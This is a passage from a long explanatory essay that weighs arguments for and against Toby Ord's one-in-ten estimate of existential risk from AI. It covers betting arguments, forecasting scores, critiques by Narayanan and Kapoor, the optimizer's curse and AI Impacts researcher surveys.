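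Masrani made the point again by parodying how Ord took the one-in-two chance of advanced AI from the expert community. In the parody, another expert replies that he has surveyed the literature and puts the chance at 0.00001 percent. An audience member then claims to be more expert than both and gives a chance over a thousand times greater than one half. Masrani thought all three arguments were invalid, since anyone could defend any number this way and nobody would learn anything.

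Mauricio, in *Maximum Expected Utility as a Normative Ideal*, accepted that if Ord's approach was legitimate, so was the imaginary expert's. But he argued that a credence based on little information should change other people's minds only a little and should prompt them to look for more information. Masrani, in *Closing thoughts (Vaden)*, was surprised and slightly dismayed that Mauricio had accepted the parallel. He suspected that in practice people who followed Mauricio's advice would believe the experts they already believed, and he recommended looking for criticism instead of experts.

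The parody weakens the one-in-two chance less than Masrani thought, because Ord drew on the 2016 survey of researchers, and one self-declared expert does not outweigh it. The survey is real data, but about opinions, so it helps only if those opinions have some connection with what will happen. The parody weakens the one-in-five chance more, because Ord relied there on his impression of what alignment researchers thought.

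Chugg took up the same problem in *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress* (December 2020), which criticised longtermism and did not discuss Ord's estimate. He wrote that one person might think work on AI safety will reduce existential risk by 5 percent and another might say 10<sup>-19</sup> percent, with no way to tell who is right. A commenter, Linch, proposed looking at how well each person had predicted other things, and added that it is easy to lie with numbers but even easier without them. Chugg preferred to judge the arguments directly, and thought that numbers for unknowable events give people a false sense of security.

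Another commenter replied that nobody has time to judge every argument that matters. Most people who believe the climate is changing rely on what climate scientists think, because they can't tell a sound technical argument from a clever false one. That is a good reason to listen to experts in general, but a less convincing reason to adopt their probabilities of an AI catastrophe, because climate scientists can test their theories against measurements and nobody has a track record of predicting this sort of event.

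### The betting argument

The best-known argument for treating degrees of belief, or credences, as probabilities uses bets. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if an event happens. Someone with a credence of 10 percent in the event should think 10 cents is a fair price and be willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price. If a person's credences break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can offer them a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that each look fair to them but together guarantee them a loss.

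Masrani's *The Credence Assumption* gives the example of a person who has a credence of 0.9 that something will happen and also 0.9 that it will not. They pay 90 cents for a ticket on each outcome, or $1.80 in total, and each ticket pays $1.00 if its outcome occurs. Only one ticket can pay out, so they lose 80 cents whatever happens. To avoid a guaranteed loss, the two credences must add up to one.

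The same reasoning supports the multiplication in Ord's estimate. Imagine someone who agrees with Ord that advanced AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving, and that humanity has a 20 percent chance of losing its future if it does, but who puts the overall risk at 5 percent. A bookmaker could offer this person three bets:

- They sell, for 5 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if AI arrives and humanity loses its future.
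- They buy, for 20 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if humanity loses its future after AI arrives. They get their money back if AI never arrives.
- They buy, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays 20 cents if AI arrives.

Each price matches one of the person's own credences. The table gives the gain or loss in cents.

| Bet | AI never arrives | AI arrives, humanity keeps its future | AI arrives, humanity loses its future |
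|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the catastrophe ticket | +5 | +5 | −95 |
| Buy the conditional ticket | 0 | −20 | +80 |
| Buy the arrival ticket | −10 | +10 | +10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The person loses 5 cents in every case. With 50 and 20 percent for the two parts, only an overall risk of 10 percent avoids a sure loss. (Nobody could expect to collect on a real catastrophe, so the prices are only a way to express how strongly the person believes each thing.)

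The betting argument doesn't require anyone to start with 50 and 20 percent. A person who gives the two parts 10 percent and 1 percent, and the whole 0.1 percent, is just as safe from the bookmaker. Masrani quotes the physicist David Wallace on this limit. Under decision theory, wanting to jump into an alligator pit isn't irrational, but someone who prefers alligator pits to beaches, and beaches to snake pits, must also prefer alligator pits to snake pits. In Masrani's parody, the betting argument rules out the audience member whose probability is greater than one, but not the expert who gives 0.00001 percent.

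Masrani also denied that people must have credences. He asked readers to write down the probability that drinking tea will burn their mouths, and doubted that they would find a number in their heads. They could count past burns, but then they would be using measurements. Mauricio replied that feelings of confidence come in degrees and change with evidence much as Bayesian credences would. For example, he might feel slightly more confident of one claim than another and much more confident of a third.

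Degrees of confidence still need not be exact numbers. According to Masrani, the idea that they are comes from Cox's theorem, which derives the rules of probability from a few assumptions about rational belief. The first assumption is that a single real number can represent each belief, and Masrani chose not to make that assumption. The betting argument does not depend on Cox's theorem, although he suggests it does, but it similarly assumes that a person has one price at which they would both buy and sell a bet.

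Without that assumption, a person can avoid a Dutch book and still have no single credence. They could agree to buy the catastrophe ticket for at most 3 cents and sell it for at least 30, matching the range Ord gave, and refuse every price in between. So the betting argument supports Mauricio's wide ranges at least as well as it supports a precise one in ten. Philosophers also disagree about how to interpret the theorems behind such arguments, as *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems* explains.

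### Forecasts of events that happen once

The accuracy of people's credences can be tested, and Mauricio cited evidence from Tetlock's superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate predictions on short-term questions. They predicted political and economic events, many without close precedent, better than chance and better than CIA forecasters with access to classified information. The same people tended to do well in round after round, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

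The blogger Scott Alexander has also published the results of his own predictions. Of the 37 predictions for 2019 that he made with 80 percent confidence, 31 came true, or 84 percent. Of the 17 he made with 90 percent confidence, 16 came true. He had no dataset of repeated trials for such predictions, but his stated confidence was close to how often he was right.

Masrani accepted the results but said that they describe Alexander, not the future. A few hundred questions from a pub quiz book would have shown the same thing without a year's wait for the answers. People can measure a coin's objective probability of landing heads by tossing it many times, but a war between North and South Korea in the next ten years will either happen or not, and there are no repeated trials from which to measure a probability.

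Mauricio conceded that a war between the Koreas has no objective probability of that kind. He replied that credences can still match something real, namely whether the event happens. Forecasters measure this match with the Brier score, which counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, then squares the difference between that number and the forecast. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50 percent to everything always scores 0.25, so a forecaster has to know something about the events to do better consistently.

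The Brier score is a fairly good answer to the quiz-book point. If events usually happen when a person gives them an 80 percent chance, that person's next "80 percent" is useful information about the event, even though the information comes from a fact about the person. Mauricio had more trouble explaining why someone facing a single choice should care what happens over many. He eventually appealed to an enormous universe in which many near-copies of each person make the same decision. Masrani found this too far removed from how people make decisions.

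The larger difficulty for Ord is that these records cover short periods, while his estimate covers a hundred years. A few days after writing *Human Decision Making*, Mauricio added a correction. He had read that the experts in Tetlock's earlier research did little better than chance when predicting five years ahead, and that Tetlock saw no evidence that anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead beyond the obvious.

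Mauricio (2020) later moved further towards Masrani's view in *Closing thoughts (Mauricio)*. In a note dated 17 September, he wrote that credences about subjects such as AGI "mean little", because there is very little data and people in a close community can easily copy one another's views. He thought people should give the possible outcomes equal weight and move far from that only with quite good evidence.

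This concession leads to estimates well above Ord's one in ten. If AI either causes an existential catastrophe this century or doesn't, giving the two possibilities equal weight makes the risk 50 percent. Adding a third possibility, that advanced AI never arrives, lowers it to 33 percent. The answer depends on how a person divides up the possibilities, and Mauricio had earlier admitted that a similar argument for starting at 50 percent felt "sketchy". He still thought that people who work on existential risk were right to concentrate on AI and engineered pandemics.

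### Deciding without a number

In 2024 Alexander again defended giving probabilities to events that happen only once and are hard to model, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He opposed the view that probabilities apply only to outcomes from a well-behaved distribution, such as the results of repeated draws. His examples were Joe Biden winning that year's election, people landing on Mars before 2050 and AI destroying humanity this century. He was defending such probabilities in general, not Ord's estimate.

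Alexander had defended probabilities without data in an earlier post, which Masrani quotes. In the post's hypothetical, NASA tells the President that a flying saucer will land in the western United States within a day. Advisers ask whether to put the military on alert, send linguists or stop an ally from firing a missile. Each time, the President answers that he has no model of alien contact and so cannot say. Alexander argued that a real president would probably alert the military but not banana plantations, and must therefore think an attack more likely than a request for bananas.

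Masrani answered that the President can decide without any probabilities. He can propose some options, criticise them with his advisers and pick the one that survives. Masrani thought that people make real decisions this way, and that it also produces new options. When a friend could not decide whether to quit his job, Masrani asked whether the friend could go part-time or take leave, rather than comparing the expected value of staying and leaving.

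This is often good advice, but it still requires a judgement about likelihood. In Masrani's version, the President rejects the banana plantations because alerting them "won't accomplish anything", which is a belief about what the aliens will probably do. But Alexander's example requires only a rough comparison. The President can think an attack is more likely than a request for bananas without a view on whether the chance of an attack is 10 percent or 0.1 percent.

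Masrani's own position on AI involves a similar judgement. He told Mauricio that he cared about the risks of unaligned AI and thought people needed to act. He had first decided to do nothing, but Yudkowsky, Alexander and others had successfully criticised that decision. He would presumably not have changed his mind over a risk he thought absurdly small, so he must think the danger likely enough to deserve time and money. But he gives no number that others could compare with Ord's.

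Some decisions would force him to be more specific. Suppose a safety measure is certain to prevent the catastrophe and costs 1 percent as much as the catastrophe would. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, the measure is worth paying for only if the risk is above 1 percent. Someone who supports it is acting as if the risk is that high, even if they never state a probability. They don't need a precise estimate, but they do have to judge whether the risk is above 1 percent.

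Masrani and Chugg answered Alexander's 2024 post on their podcast, in the episode *69 contra scott alexander on probability*. They responded to each of his five arguments and repeated that they were not defending frequentism.

### One in ten or one in a thousand

Elliott Thornley, who defended longtermism against Masrani, claimed that people must assign probabilities or be open to a Dutch book (a set of bets that loses money whatever happens), and that every "reasonable-seeming" assignment supports longtermist projects. The Dutch book argument supports at most the first claim. It doesn't show which assignments are reasonable, so a person who calls an estimate of one in a thousand unreasonable needs other grounds.

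Ord and someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand can both be consistent. By Bayes' rule, the second person would need evidence that favours catastrophe by 111 to one to reach Ord's 10 percent. Whether such evidence exists depends on Ord's arguments about intelligence, goals and control. To be consistent, both people only have to adjust their estimates correctly once they have decided how strong those arguments are.

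Waiting to see what happens would hardly settle whether Ord's 10 percent or another person's 0.1 percent is the better estimate. If a century passes without a catastrophe, Ord will have given that outcome 90 percent and the other person 99.9 percent, so the result would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.11. Fifty independent risks with the same two estimates would be a much better test, because the chance that none of them happens is about half a percent if Ord is right and 95 percent if the other person is. No such set of AI catastrophes exists. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept probabilities for one-off events in principle, but they think estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy.

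## The objection that the number is too unreliable to act on

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor object to using forecasts of existential risk from AI in public policy, because the existing estimates are so poorly supported. They do not object to such forecasts as an academic exercise or as a help to companies and other private decision-makers.

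Narayanan and Kapoor's essay concerns forecasts of human extinction, a narrower outcome than Ord's existential catastrophe, and does not mention Ord or *The Precipice*. They say that an estimate of 10 percent over a few decades would be high enough to make AI risk a top priority for society, but only as an illustration, and Ord's estimate covers a hundred years. Their argument still applies to his number because he relied on the kinds of evidence they criticise.

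They hold governments to a higher standard than individuals. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that wants to stop companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify must justify the loss to everyone who would have benefited, and it can only do so if the forecaster has given it reasons to pass on. By this standard, Ord's estimate could be good enough for a philosopher deciding what to work on but not good enough to support a law.

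### Past cases, theory and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right. A forecaster can point to past cases, derive the number from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Car insurers estimate risk from accidents among similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20 percent depending on which data they choose. Political events are harder to estimate. Tetlock noted that a Greek exit from the euro had no precedent in 2015, but a forecaster could still compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency conversions. For extinction from AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps anyone judge whether developers will build superintelligent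 AI or lose control of it. Ord's comparison between humans and chimpanzees gives a reason to worry about more intelligent machines, but it also provides no rate from which to calculate the risk.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. In one Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes can put his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two in three because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids in a similar way. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture.

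AI has no theory of that kind. Some researchers estimate how much computation the human brain performs and assume that AGI will need about as much. Narayanan and Kapoor find these assumptions far shakier than those about asteroids, and point out that the estimates do not address loss of control. In Ord's calculation, the estimates could inform the one-in-two chance that AI more intelligent than humans arrives, but not the one-in-five chance of existential catastrophe if it does.

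The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this judgement must itself draw on past cases or some theory, so asking people to trust it only spares the forecaster from explaining it. They argue that forecasters have little to draw on, citing a 2022 forecasting tournament in which estimates of the risk still differed by orders of magnitude after months of discussion. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has given such figures himself, as saying that anyone who estimates these probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

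The wording of a question can also greatly change the answer. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, describes a survey of college graduates whose median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2 percent. Researchers then gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, to people from the same sample and asked them for the risk in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. Members of the public may be easier to sway than Ord, but an estimate that depends so heavily on how the question is asked cannot reflect a settled belief.

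The same blogger describes a mistake that resembles Ord's way of choosing a starting point. A friend who knows nothing about supervolcanoes thinks it would be arrogant to be 99 percent sure that Yellowstone will not have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, so he puts the risk at 5 percent. Scientists put it at roughly 1 in 14,000, so his modesty led him to an estimate about 700 times too high. The same criticism would apply to Ord's wide range of first impressions if he did not also have arguments about intelligence and control.

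Narayanan and Kapoor think that combining many opinions does not solve the problem, because the people in a sample may share the same biases, and those who answer surveys may differ from those who do not. They say that policymakers should ignore a survey that only reports researchers' aggregate answers, which would rule out Ord's main source for the one-in-two chance. They are more favourable to forecasts of clearly defined AI milestones, because a forecaster can build up a record on these. The arrival of AI that outperforms humans at almost every task is closer to such a milestone than the loss of humanity's future is, although people may disagree about whether it has happened.

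### What a track record can reveal

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions would not reveal a habit of overestimating rare events. They show this with two scoring rules, which are formulas for grading forecasts once the outcomes are known. So if Ord cannot fully explain the one-in-five chance, his accuracy on other questions may not be a good reason to trust it.

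The Brier rule, which Mauricio cited, squares a forecast's error. The logarithmic rule takes the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and scores closer to zero are better. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecast of 80 percent scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it does not.

Imagine two forecasters, F and G, who somehow know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it. G does too, except that G never goes below 1 percent, so a risk of one in a million becomes one in a hundred. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F is the better forecaster by design, and the question is how many forecasts it takes before F has a 95 percent chance of scoring better than G. If ε is the lowest probability that G will give, the calculation runs as follows:

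1. F and G treat events differently only when the true probability is below ε, which is a fraction ε of all events.
2. On those events, F's average advantage is roughly proportional to ε under the logarithmic rule and to ε² under the Brier rule.
3. Averaged over all events, the advantage shrinks to about ε² and ε³.
4. The effect of luck on an average score falls with the square root of the number of forecasts. For luck to become smaller than F's advantage, the number of forecasts must be around 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier rule.

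With a floor of 1 percent, that means about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule and a trillion under the Brier rule, more than anyone will ever make. The same formulas give much smaller numbers for someone who never forecasts below 10 percent.

| Lowest probability G will give | Forecasts needed, logarithmic rule | Forecasts needed, Brier rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 100 million | 1 trillion |
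| 10 percent | 10,000 | 1 million |

These sizes are rough because the formulas leave out constant factors. They are large partly because F and G answer different questions, so each has luck the other does not share. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out when their scores were compared. About a hundred thousand forecasts would then be enough to detect the 1 percent floor under either rule, and about a thousand would be enough for the 10 percent floor.

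A simpler calibration check would probably also catch a forecaster who never gives a probability below 10 percent. The events they put at 10 percent would have true probabilities between 0 and 10 percent, averaging 5 percent, so about 10 out of 200 would happen instead of 20. The scoring argument is therefore strong when the dispute is between 1 percent and one in a million, but much weaker when applied to someone who habitually says 10 percent.

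Ord is willing to give very low probabilities, and his table goes down to one in a billion for stellar explosions. The worry is that he overestimates the risk from AI in particular, which forecasts about other subjects might never reveal. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a forecaster who is excellent at calling elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Few people would believe the forecast, because skill at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting alien landings. This is a better objection to Ord's estimate than the calculation about rare events, and it would still hold however many forecasts he had made about politics.

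Waiting for the outcome takes too long, so some researchers use reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this has worked for questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. But forecasters asked about extinction from AI may copy a published median, so they could agree only because they had read the same report.

### Reasons the numbers might run high

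Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are systematically too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and forecasting attracts people who already worry about existential risk. Among people who work on AI safety, they add, a high p(doom) (informally, someone's probability of an AI catastrophe) has become a way to show commitment.

They also blame the logarithmic rule, which gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen. The rule also penalises less extreme errors unevenly. If the true risk is 10 percent, a forecaster who says 0.1 percent loses about 0.37 points on average compared with someone who knows the truth. If the true risk is 0.1 percent and the forecaster says 10 percent, the average loss is only about 0.10. Someone who is unsure which figure is right therefore has a reason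 to lean towards the high one. The Brier rule penalises both errors equally.

Nobody was grading Ord, so this incentive does not explain his number. But a footnote to the essay makes a more exact complaint that does apply to him. A forecaster with a wide range of possible values does best by reporting their average, while readers may take that number to be the middle of the range. Ord's number is an average of this kind, so it may be far above the middle of his range. The average is the right figure for comparing expected costs and benefits, but a poor guide to what Ord would most expect to find if he learned more.

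The essay leaves out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor say they find those reasons less persuasive, and that the burden of proof lies with people who use high estimates to justify restrictions. That may be a sound political principle, but it makes the essay a one-sided guide to whether 10 percent is too high or too low.

### Uncertainty in both directions

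Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of possible risk levels and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development because they think these are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk.

Aryeh Englander questioned this last step in the comments on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter in which the essay appeared. He asked how the authors could be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make matters worse if nobody can estimate the risk. He was willing to support policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high. He argued only that governments cannot decide whether to restrict AI on the basis of ignorance, not that they should restrict it.

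A government can place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions without claiming to know that the danger is small. But the claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk is also a forecast about AI and existential catastrophe, and it is based on no more past cases than Ord's estimate.

Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, also replied to the essay. She noted that Narayanan and Kapoor judge likelihood themselves when they defend policies for "a range of possible estimates", and asked which range they meant. She thought numbers were better than words for such judgements because people understand words so differently. When an intelligence analyst asked 23 NATO officers what various expressions of likelihood meant to them, their answers varied widely. Narayanan and Kapoor offer a counterexample in Lina Khan, then the chair of the US Federal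 Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. That is about a thousand times more than they would accept from an optimist. But Khan's number at least showed that they disagreed, which the word "optimist" alone would not have done.

Hickman's evidence that forecasts can help without a clear set of past cases came from the war in Ukraine. On 11 December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34 percent on 15 December, 45 percent on 28 January and 70 percent on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecast could have informed policy. Unlike Ord, however, the forecasters had troop movements and diplomatic news to follow, and they learned the answer within weeks.

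Hickman thought that the exact p(doom) mattered less to policymakers than the events that would change it. She imagined a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happens, the sceptic raises the estimate to one in a thousand. A second person, who starts at 10 percent and fully expects such an attack, barely changes theirs. Recording these expectations in advance would help each side notice when events counted against its view.

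The sceptic's numbers in this example are inconsistent. A 1 percent chance of an attack followed by a one-in-a-thousand risk makes one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's starting figure. To be consistent, the sceptic could raise the estimate to at most one in 10,000 after an attack. The mistake does little harm to Hickman's argument. It also shows one advantage of numbers, since nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only called the risk "negligible".

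Another reader, Malcolm Sharpe, argued that a government could not decide what to do from p(doom) alone, even if the number were reliable, because it needs to know how much a particular measure would change the risk. He thought AI had no baseline comparable to the climate scenario in which nobody tries to cut emissions, since companies work on making their systems controllable simply to sell a good product. Ord's estimate has a similar problem. It includes the response he expects from humanity, and he gave no figure for the risk from AI without that response, so the estimate can't be used to work out how much any extra measure would reduce the risk.

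### Policy without a single probability

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor described a broader alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The paper compares AI with earlier technologies that people controlled and adopted gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, but they do not try to quantify probabilities. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal and to prepare for catastrophes by building resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harm. They argue that drastic measures premised on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things much worse.

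According to Austin ML Journal Club's summary, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the essay again contrasts estimates of AI risk with the accident data used to set insurance prices. Under the essay's proposals, governments would fund research on the risks that arise when people use AI, monitor those risks, and protect democratic institutions. Some of these measures would help however AI develops, while others assume that it stays under human control. Someone who accepts Ord's one-in-ten estimate could support almost all of them, but would doubt that they are enough.

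The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, including the claim that people can keep AI safe through control alone, without giving it the right goals. It also objects to putting "speculative" risks in a category of their own. On that view, policymakers should not treat a risk differently from others just because data on it are lacking, which is close to what Ord says about sceptical priors.

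Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology replaces the single probability with two numbers, which he calls Belief and Plausibility. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates them with a die that has three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three unknown sides. Only one side in six is certain to have a star, so the Belief in a star is one in six. Up to four sides could have one, so the Plausibility is four in six. A person who goes by the visible sides alone would put the probability at one in three.

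Lohn divides an expert's view into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, which together add up to one. He calculates the probability by comparing the first two and leaving ignorance out. Ord's 10 percent could then stand for very different views:

| | Certain of catastrophe (Belief) | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
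| No ignorance | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Almost total ignorance | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.99 | 0.991 |

The top row describes someone who knows a lot and thinks catastrophe unlikely, and the bottom row describes someone who has hardly any evidence either way and cannot rule it out. Ord's description of his own reasoning is much closer to the bottom row. Lohn thinks a high Plausibility may lead to more aggressive policy, so doubt about Ord's number would not automatically be a reason to do less.

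This method has problems too. Lohn admits that different ways of combining experts' judgments can give different and sometimes strange results. In his example, two experts are 15 and 20 percent confident of a catastrophe. Their combined Belief is 32 percent if they assign the remaining 85 and 80 percent to ignorance, but only 3 or 4 percent if they assign it to safety. A Plausibility near one is also easy to reach, since any danger that nobody has studied has one. Koehler raised a similar worry about Ord's wide starting range.

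Ignorance does not always justify a low probability, either. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, examines a model in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and an AI catastrophe. He argues that, because of how the layers are related, a person with no reason to favour one possibility over another should put the risk higher than it may first appear.

### The optimizer's curse

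Even an unbiased forecaster can overestimate the largest item in a list. If someone estimates many quantities with random errors and ranks the results, overestimated items tend to rise towards the top, so the item ranked first is likely to be an overestimate. This effect is called the optimizer's curse, and it may apply to Ord's estimate for AI, which is the largest in his table.

In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (June 2026), titotal tried to estimate how large the effect might be. In one example, two threats have true risks of 0.25 and 1 percent. The evaluator estimates the second almost correctly, at 1.1 percent, but overestimates the first by a factor of eight, at 2 percent. The smaller threat then ranks first only because of the error.

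The full model is a simulation with four steps:

1. The computer draws 100 threats from a power law with a minimum risk of one in 10 million. With the chosen settings, threats ten times as dangerous are about ten times as rare.
2. It multiplies each true risk by a random error. About 68 percent of the estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth, in either direction.
3. It ranks the estimates and compares the top one with that threat's true risk.
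4. It repeats the process thousands of times.

The evaluator overestimated the top threat by a median factor of about 60,000. In one run it put the top threat at 6.64 percent when the true risk was 0.00002 percent. The blogger thought the top ten estimates from this run looked fairly similar to Ord's estimates for human-made risks, but had deliberately chosen a scale that would make them look similar.

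The result depends heavily on the settings. With ten threats, about the length of Ord's table, the median overestimate falls to roughly 1,000. The blogger defends using 100 threats, arguing that people consider and dismiss many that never reach a published list. Each extra factor of ten in the typical error multiplies the overestimate by about 100. The evaluator can even underestimate the top threat if there are few threats, errors are small, the bias towards optimism is strong and the power law makes large risks common.

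Dividing Ord's one in ten by 1,000 gives one in 10,000, and dividing it by 60,000 gives about one in 600,000. The blogger does not propose either figure as a correction and says the analysis is not rigorous enough to justify a precise number. Nobody can check the model against real extinctions. It also leaves out the possibility that an evaluator makes similar errors about many threats, which would probably weaken the curse.

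One reader of the post, dan.pandori, objected that the choice of settings fully explained the result, because the true risks differed by a factor of only about 100 while the errors covered eight orders of magnitude. In reply, titotal ran the model with a wider range of true risks and smaller errors. The median overestimate fell to a factor of a little over 100, still large but hundreds of times smaller than the headline figure.

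Jack_S objected that the model contains almost no serious threats to begin with, and that nobody in it ever learns from evidence. The arithmetic supports the first objection. Under the default settings, a given threat has a one-in-a-million chance of having a true risk of 10 percent or more, so the chance that any of the 100 does is about one in 10,000. Because these settings make it almost certain that Ord is wrong before any errors are added, the model's results are not independent evidence that he is.

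The blogger and Jack_S also disagreed about why so many people put AI near the top of the list of risks. Random errors should put a different risk first each time, but separate groups keep naming AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The blogger suggested that an early overestimate of AI risk had spread through a closely connected community that included Ord. Jack_S found it implausible that researchers from very different backgrounds, including Hinton and academics in China, had all absorbed the same error rather than been persuaded by the arguments. Ord did rely on people in that community for the one-in-five chance, so a shared error could have reached his estimate, but the model cannot show that there was one.

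### A small example of the correction

The standard remedy for the curse is to combine each estimate with a prior for how large such risks usually are. A simple version works with powers of ten, so that 10 percent is −1 and one in 10,000 is −4:

corrected value = m + w × (estimate − m), where w = s² / (s² + e²)

Here m is the middle of the prior, s is the spread of true risks around it, and e is the typical size of the error, with s and e also measured in powers of ten. The weight w sets how far the corrected value moves from the prior toward the estimate. When errors are large compared with the spread of true risks, w is small and the corrected value stays near the prior.

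The table applies this to an estimate of 10 percent.

| Middle of the prior | Spread of true risks (s) | Typical error (e) | Weight (w) | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | about 0.04 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | about 0.3 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | about 2.5 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | about 3 percent |
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 percent |

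The same estimate ends up anywhere from 0.04 to 10 percent, depending only on the assumptions. Each corrected figure is the median of the person's new range of beliefs. The mean is higher, and in the second row it is about 1.2 percent instead of 0.3.

Someone who has already combined an estimate with the right prior does not need to reduce it again because it came first in a ranking. So whether Ord should lower his number depends on his prior. His first impression of the risk from AI was already high, so he would see little reason for a large reduction, while someone who thinks most alleged threats to humanity are harmless would lower the number a lot. Jim Buhler raised a related problem in the comments. People who compare health charities know roughly how effective such charities usually are, but it is unclear what could serve as a prior for existential risks.

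But Ord could not use a high prior for every proposed threat. Ten independent threats at 10 percent each would leave humanity with only about a 35 percent chance of getting through the century, so his arguments about intelligence and control have to justify the exception for AI.

The correction can also change which threat ranks first when some estimates are more uncertain than others. In a version of the simulation with 50 well-understood threats and 50 speculative ones, the top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one but was actually a quarter as dangerous. If every estimate is equally uncertain, they all move towards the prior in the same proportion and the order stays the same. MaxReith pointed out that in this case it is still best to work on the threat with the highest estimate, however inflated the number.

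Ord puts the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war, but titotal argued that someone could accept both estimates and still reasonably conclude that nuclear war is the greater danger. The small example can produce this reversal. With the prior in its first row, an error of 2 lowers the AI risk from 10 percent to about 0.04 percent. If the error for nuclear war is only 0.5, its risk falls from 0.1 percent to about 0.06 percent, which makes it the greater risk. If the error for nuclear war is 1, the AI risk remains slightly higher.

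Jack_S thought a very uncertain threat might still be the better one to work on. If careful research could show whether the danger is real, the answer would help many other people decide where to put their effort. Researchers have less to learn about a risk that is already well understood.

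## Surveys of researchers and the claim that half of them say ten percent

Few machine learning researchers have answered Ord by name, but thousands have given a probability of catastrophe in surveys by AI Impacts. The group ran these surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Their questions about catastrophe concern AI risk in general and do not mention Ord. The surveys are also the source of the claim, which spread widely in 2023, that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction from AI.

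### Four rounds of one survey

For its 2016 and 2022 surveys, AI Impacts invited people who had recently published at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys, reports that the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences gave answers very similar to those of the whole group, so the wider invitation probably had little effect on the results.

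AI Impacts did not publish the December 2024 survey until September 2026. The figures for it are second-hand, from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, and *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech technology site SMARTmania.

| Survey | Authors invited from | Respondents | Response rate |
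|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | 21 percent |
| June to August 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 17 percent |
| October 2023 | Six venues | 2,778 | 15 percent |
| December 2024 | The same six venues | 2,052, of whom 1,580 counted | 10 percent |

In the latest round, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses, then removed the replies of people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

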